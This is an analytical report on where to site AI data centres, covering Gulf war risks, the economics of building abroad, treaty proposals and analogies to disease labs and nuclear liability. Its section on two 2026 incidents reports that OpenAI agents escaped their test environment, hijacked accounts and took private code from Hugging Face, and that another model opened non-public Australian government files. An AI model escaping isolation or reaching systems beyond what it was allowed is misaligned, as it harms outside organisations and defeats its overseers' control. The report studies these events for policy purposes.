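On 1 March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, the strikes caused structural damage and cut power, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that Iran had targeted the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence work. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

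In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed its location on a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked during the war. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that data centres across the region could be targets if the fighting resumed.

Khazna says its existing data centres kept running throughout the conflict and that construction of the campus continued without delays. But six people familiar with the project told Reuters that the UAE was revising the plan. The first phase would go ahead with extra protection, while the rest would probably become a network of smaller sites, some underground. Officials were also considering air defences and putting the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 says only that work is progressing as planned and that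 it keeps the details under review.

Splitting the campus across several sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. The UAE would also have to defend many places instead of one.

### Brookings' four risks

Brookings groups the security risks of advanced AI data centres abroad into four kinds. Spies or insiders could steal a model or sabotage the equipment. The host's laws could force a company to disclose data or change how it operates. If much of America's AI computing moved abroad, hosts could use it as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and the United States might have to promise to defend the sites. Finally, an enemy could attack them.

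An agreement can reduce some of these risks more than others. A host can promise immunity from its own courts, as Luxembourg did, and allow American guards or inspectors, but it can't guarantee that a facility will be safe from enemy drones. Brookings makes this point about physical safety and adds that air defences may not stop a long series of cheap drone attacks. A contract can only settle who pays after an attack.

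The Brookings paper sets out a research programme, so it doesn't estimate how likely any of these events are. Google's charitable arm funds the project, and Google is one of the eight companies approved to bring chips into the UAE, though the paper doesn't seem to promote building there.

### The case for building in the Gulf

The main commercial attraction of building in the UAE is speed. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a data centre takes about 22 months from approval to operation there, before any delay from the war, and 24 months in the United States. At their model's rate for short delays to a 100 MW US site, a two-month lead is worth roughly $120 million. An 18-month delay to the same site costs $877 million in the model. If these figures also apply in the UAE, a developer that cares only about timing would do better to build in the United States if it puts the chance of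 an 18-month war delay above about 14%.

If the American site would have to wait an extra year for power, the UAE's lead would be worth about $660 million, and the developer should build there unless it put the chance of the long delay above about 75%. A company with a grid connection in Texas and one still waiting for a connection in Virginia could therefore reasonably disagree about building in Abu Dhabi. Neither figure accounts for the chips the developer might lose in an attack.

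The Gulf also offers capital. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that OpenAI signed several agreements there and that regional funds were discussing a share in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The Commerce Department also cites location as a reason to build in Abu Dhabi, since nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km. Proximity matters less for language models, whose answers take far longer to produce than to transmit.

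The diplomatic argument for these deals is that supplying chips secures the host country's cooperation. The United States wanted the UAE to move away from Chinese technology, and the UAE says it has committed to American suppliers. The UAE also carried out dozens of airstrikes against Iran and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. An American official quoted by Hindustan Times said this had shown the UAE to be a reliable ally. But the alliance also gives Iran a reason to attack data centres in the UAE.

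Critics also question whose interests the deal serves. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats call this a major conflict of interest, which the White House denies. Even if the investment did not influence the chip rule, the suspicion gives a future administration a reason to reopen the deal.

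Brookings recommends deciding which kinds of computing can go to which countries, and on what conditions. One option is to keep training in the United States and use Gulf sites to answer users' questions. If a drone hit a Gulf site, the operator could send those questions elsewhere, and no training run would stop. But Gulf sites would still need copies of the model, so this division protects less against theft than against attack.

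## Facilities for dangerous models

A siting bargain works best when the people at risk live near the site, because a developer can then find them, tell them about the risk and pay them. But a dangerous AI model can harm people anywhere on a computer network if a thief copies it, a customer misuses it, or it acts in ways its developer never authorised. The host jurisdiction can consent only for its own residents, who may be no more exposed than people in another country.

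### Benefits nearby, risks far away

Suppose a site that tests dangerous models leaves its host $30 million better off after all local costs and risks. It also has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage elsewhere, an expected loss of $100 million. The host gains by accepting the site, but the world loses unless the site brings outsiders at least $70 million in benefits.

O'Hare's theory of compensation dealt with cases where a few households block a plant that would help millions of people a little. With a dangerous model, by contrast, a few people gain a lot and millions may each bear a small risk. If the $10 billion of damage fell evenly on 10 million people, each would face an expected loss of $10, which would give them little reason to attend a planning meeting. Host communities may therefore accept too many of these facilities.

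### Two incidents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' safeguards and was running them as agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision. The models escaped their isolated test environment, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and downloaded private code. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that OpenAI noticed the intrusion on 19 July, six days after it ended, and told Hugging Face the next day.

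An independent researcher in Germany later found that OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site in May, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. There is no evidence that this earlier attempt got into Hugging Face's systems.

In the second incident, in June, an OpenAI model researching medicine spending opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model had seen personal medical records. Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that OpenAI learned of the incident in August and on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened, told the agency that runs the portal. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* adds that OpenAI's models had also obtained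 information they should not have from state services in Victoria and New South Wales.

Moving OpenAI's computers to another county or country would not have protected Hugging Face or the Australian government, because the agents reached both over the internet. Better isolation might have protected them. The incidents are good evidence that a model can reach outsiders, but they are weak evidence that it would do them severe harm, because the known damage was limited.

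Australia responded by planning rules that would apply to AI companies wherever their computers are. The government has accepted recommendations that companies must report such incidents immediately and that a new regulator should assess models and impose penalties. Companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose an incident, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027 and is considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

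These rules would give an exposed country some power over a site it doesn't host, but they depend on the company having staff, assets or customers in that country. A company with none of these could more easily ignore the country's regulator. OpenAI has customers in Australia and told the Australian parliament that it would welcome mandatory reporting.

### What location still decides

Location still largely determines which government can inspect, guard or shut down a site. Police can enter a building on their own territory, and a local utility can cut off its power, while a foreign government usually has to ask the host government.

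Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that inspectors currently need physical access to AI chips to verify what the chips are doing. They think intelligence agencies could easily find a site with 100,000 H100 chips, and probably one with 10,000, but might struggle to find a group of fewer than 100. A large training run is therefore hard to hide from the host jurisdiction or to continue against its wishes.

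A finished model is much easier to move than a data centre. At 2 bytes per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. If someone steals a copy, the host government can shut down the original site but not the thief's computers. The government therefore has the most control while the developer is training the model and before anyone has copied it.

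### Four proposals for siting advanced AI

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models in a joint project with private companies. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by a research group at Oxford, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a partnership that would make middle-sized economies less dependent on the United States and China. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that rival powers will sabotage one another's most threatening AI projects, and recommends building large data centres in remote areas.

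| Proposal | Who hosts | Who inspects | What is left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | Any member country, at declared sites | Member countries, coordinated by an international body; US and Chinese inspectors approve larger training runs | How to divide capacity among countries; whether towns can refuse |
| US-led allied project | The United States | US security agencies guard the site; an international agency could oversee it | Which part of the United States |
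| Oxford blueprint | A few of the member countries | Not specified | Which members host, and who may enter their sites |
| Remote siting | Any country with a large AI project | Rival states, perhaps with the help of AI systems | Which remote places; how rivals would agree on inspections |

The MIRI treaty is the most detailed. Any linked group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (worth about $500,000) would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. At the ratio of power to chips at Amazon's New Carlisle campus, 16 H100s need about 20 kW, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the campus's power. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, but smaller groups of chips might have to move into them. Countries would have to keep the number of sites low enough for inspectors to monitor them all.

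The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a limit slightly below what some developers were already using in 2025. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. Each government could therefore stop a run in the other's country, which gives it a say over risks that start outside its borders. Australia would have no such veto, although other countries might later join the council that governs the treaty.

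The 16-chip threshold wouldn't stop someone from using a stolen model. A trillion-parameter model compressed to half a byte per parameter would take up 500 gigabytes and fit in the memory of seven H100s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once a dangerous model exists, controlling its use would require more invasive measures, and their treaty focuses on preventing anyone from training one. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

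Belfield's project would rely more on guarding the model. US security agencies would run the site's physical security, computer security and staff vetting. He writes that in 2024 no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, at which a company could probably stop criminal gangs and insiders. Allies would share the cost and could object or withdraw, but the US government would probably make the final decisions.

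He considers spreading the computers across several countries, but expects this to cost more, weaken security and make monitoring harder. His choice of one heavily guarded site is sensible for training. But he also suggests that the project might send copies of the finished model to licensed organisations in each partner country. Each copy would need similar protection, so several countries would host dangerous-model facilities.

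The Oxford blueprint is mainly about independence rather than containing dangerous models. Abecassis and colleagues want fewer main facilities than members, so that each facility can attract enough researchers. They also want to minimise the use of computers that are in non-member countries or foreign-owned. Members would have to choose the hosts and would probably give those not chosen some compensation, as with ITER.

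### Building far from cities

*Superintelligence Strategy* bases its advice about remote sites on the Cold War practice of placing missile silos far from large populations, so that fewer people would be in danger if a rival attacked a data centre. Scher and colleagues considered requiring remote sites in their treaty but decided against it. They think a government could probably shut down a data centre without much harm to its surroundings, and many data centres are already near cities.

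Remote siting is a reasonable precaution against an attack on the building, but it doesn't protect people whom the model reaches over a network. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a larger danger that remote siting also doesn't prevent. A government could fire missiles at a data centre because it wrongly believes a rival is training its most advanced AI there, and so risk a nuclear war.

A remote site may also make local consent too easy to buy. At New York's recommended rate of $1 million per megawatt, the host of a 1 GW site would receive $1 billion, or $500,000 per resident in a town of 2,000. Most residents might gladly accept, but their agreement would be weak evidence that the site was safe for everyone else.

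### Laboratories for dangerous diseases

Disease laboratories raise a similar problem, because an infection can spread far beyond the town that agreed to host one. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security invited proposals to host a laboratory for studying foot-and-mouth disease and other threats to livestock. It received 29 proposals from 21 states and chose finalists in Kansas, Texas, Georgia, Mississippi and North Carolina. Local opposition weakened North Carolina's bid. Kansas won in 2008 and contributed about $300 million. A group behind the Texas bid sued over the choice.

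Foot-and-mouth disease rarely affects people, but an outbreak can close export markets to farmers across a whole country. This happened in Britain in 2007, after the virus escaped from a laboratory site in Surrey. For decades the US government had studied the live virus only on Plum Island, off the coast of New York. Kansas, which agreed to host a laboratory for this work, offered nearby researchers and an animal health industry, but it is also one of the country's main cattle states. Ranchers in Nebraska and Texas were not part of that agreement, though an outbreak in Kansas could close their export markets too.

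Congress protected the outsiders by making construction money depend on safety reviews. In 2010 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, used the department's figures to calculate a nearly 70% chance that the virus would escape and infect animals over the laboratory's 50-year life. An escape would cause $9 billion to $50 billion in damage, so the expected loss was about $6 billion to $35 billion. The laboratory eventually cost $1.25 billion to build.

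The department changed the design and in 2012 estimated the chance at 0.11%, although reviewers doubted it was that low. The laboratory opened in 2023. Ranchers outside Kansas had no vote on the site, but their representatives in Congress could demand a safer building. People in other countries have no comparable legislature that could demand safer handling of an American AI model.

In Boston, the strongest opposition came from the laboratory's neighbours. In 2003 the federal government gave Boston University a grant for a laboratory that could handle diseases such as Ebola, in a densely populated part of the city. Residents sued, and a state court found that the environmental review should have considered the release of a contagious disease and a site in a less crowded area. The state's highest court agreed in 2007. The university finished the building in 2008 but did not start work at the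 highest level of containment until 2018.

Residents had some reason for distrust. In early 2005 they learned that three researchers at another of the university's laboratories had caught tularaemia, a serious bacterial infection, in 2004. As with the Australian portal, people who might have been at risk heard about the accident only months later.

The lawsuits forced the government to compare Boston with a suburban site and a rural one. Its final assessment found that the risk to the public was very low at all three and differed little between them. If that is right, containment mattered more than distance from the city. The same is probably true of AI models, which can leave a remote site as quickly as an urban one if both sites have the same internet connection. The ten-year delay also shows that neighbours can stop work at a site even when they bear only part of the risk, so a developer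 needs to get their consent as well as protect outsiders.

### Urenco's shared plants

Belfield compares his project to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends it to power stations in several countries. The machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also make material for bombs. Urenco, a European enrichment company, is a real example of countries sharing this hazardous technology. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed by treaty in 1970 to develop it together, and each now has a plant, at Capenhurst, Almelo and Gronau. A joint committee of the three governments supervises the company and must make its decisions unanimously. International inspectors check that nobody diverts the uranium.

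Having a plant in each country gives each partner some protection from the others. Iran invested in a similar project in the 1970s, with a plant in France, and never received the enriched uranium it expected. Members of the Oxford partnership might have the same worry if only a few of them host its computers. They could give non-hosts a copy of each model, but each copy would also need to be guarded.

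Urenco's arrangements controlled its uranium better than they protected its centrifuge designs. In the mid-1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer at a Dutch subcontractor, took designs to Pakistan, which used them to make nuclear weapons. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

A stolen model could be worse than stolen designs, because Pakistan needed years to turn the designs into working plants, while a thief with suitable chips could start using a model almost immediately. Joint ownership and inspections would therefore have to cover the chips, copies of the model, and the staff and suppliers with access to those copies.

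### Paying victims in other countries

The main nuclear liability treaties, of 1960 and 1963, give accident victims in other member countries the same rights to compensation as those in the host country, but they normally have to claim in the host's courts. The plant's operator alone is liable, whether or not it was at fault, so victims don't have to find out which supplier made a mistake. The operator must also carry insurance or another financial guarantee.

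In return, the treaties allow governments to cap what the operator owes. For most western European members, amendments that took effect in 2022 provide at least €1.5 billion per accident. The operator pays the first €700 million, the host government covers the next €500 million, and the member governments together pay the last €300 million.

Another treaty, in force since 2015, sets up an international fund and reserves half of it for victims outside the host country. Governments contribute only after an accident, mostly in proportion to their nuclear capacity, at roughly $400 per megawatt of heat output. An AI fund could also charge by the megawatt, but at that rate 30 GW of AI data centres would raise only $12 million. To raise $10 billion, the fund would have to charge about $333,000 per megawatt, a third of what New York advises towns to ask for.

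These treaties have two weaknesses that an AI version would probably share. They bind only the countries that join, and the Soviet Union had not joined when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. It paid nothing to the foreign farmers whose land and animals were contaminated by the fallout. The caps can be far too low. The operator of Japan's Fukushima plant has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation since the 2011 accident, about 40 times the €1.5 billion available under the European arrangement.

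A low liability cap also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose a developer expects a $60 million profit from a site that has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage elsewhere. With full liability, it would expect to pay $100 million in damages, so it would make the site safer or not build it. With a $2 billion cap, it would expect to pay only $20 million, so it would build the site and leave victims or their governments to bear the other $80 million of expected damage. The cap would have to exceed $6 billion to stop the developer from building a site this risky, and the developer would need enough insurance or assets to pay.

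The rule that only one company is liable would be useful for AI, because one company may own the building, another may run the chips and a third may have developed the model. The developer seems the best one to hold liable in most cases, since it decides how to test and isolate the model.

Theft is harder to deal with. The original nuclear treaties kept an operator liable for stolen material for up to 20 years after the theft. A similar rule would give developers a strong reason to guard their models. But a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the developer may not know about the theft.

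Victims must also be able to prove which model harmed them. This may be difficult after an attack over the internet, whereas scientists can often trace radioactive fallout to a plant. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI acknowledged some of its agents' activity only after outsiders had made it public. A liability treaty would therefore need to impose a duty to keep records and report incidents, similar to the duty Australia is planning. Even a generous treaty would not help in the worst case that MIRI fears, because no one would be left to claim compensation.

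A host could add some of these protections to its own agreement without waiting for a treaty. It could require the developer to carry insurance for damage abroad, accept claims from foreign victims in local courts, and give anyone its models have affected a warning within, say, three days. But a town has little reason to use its bargaining power to protect people elsewhere, and the developer could choose another town that didn't ask for these terms. National governments are better placed to insist on them. The United States already makes chip exports to the UAE conditional on security standards, and could add a condition that developers be liable to foreign victims.
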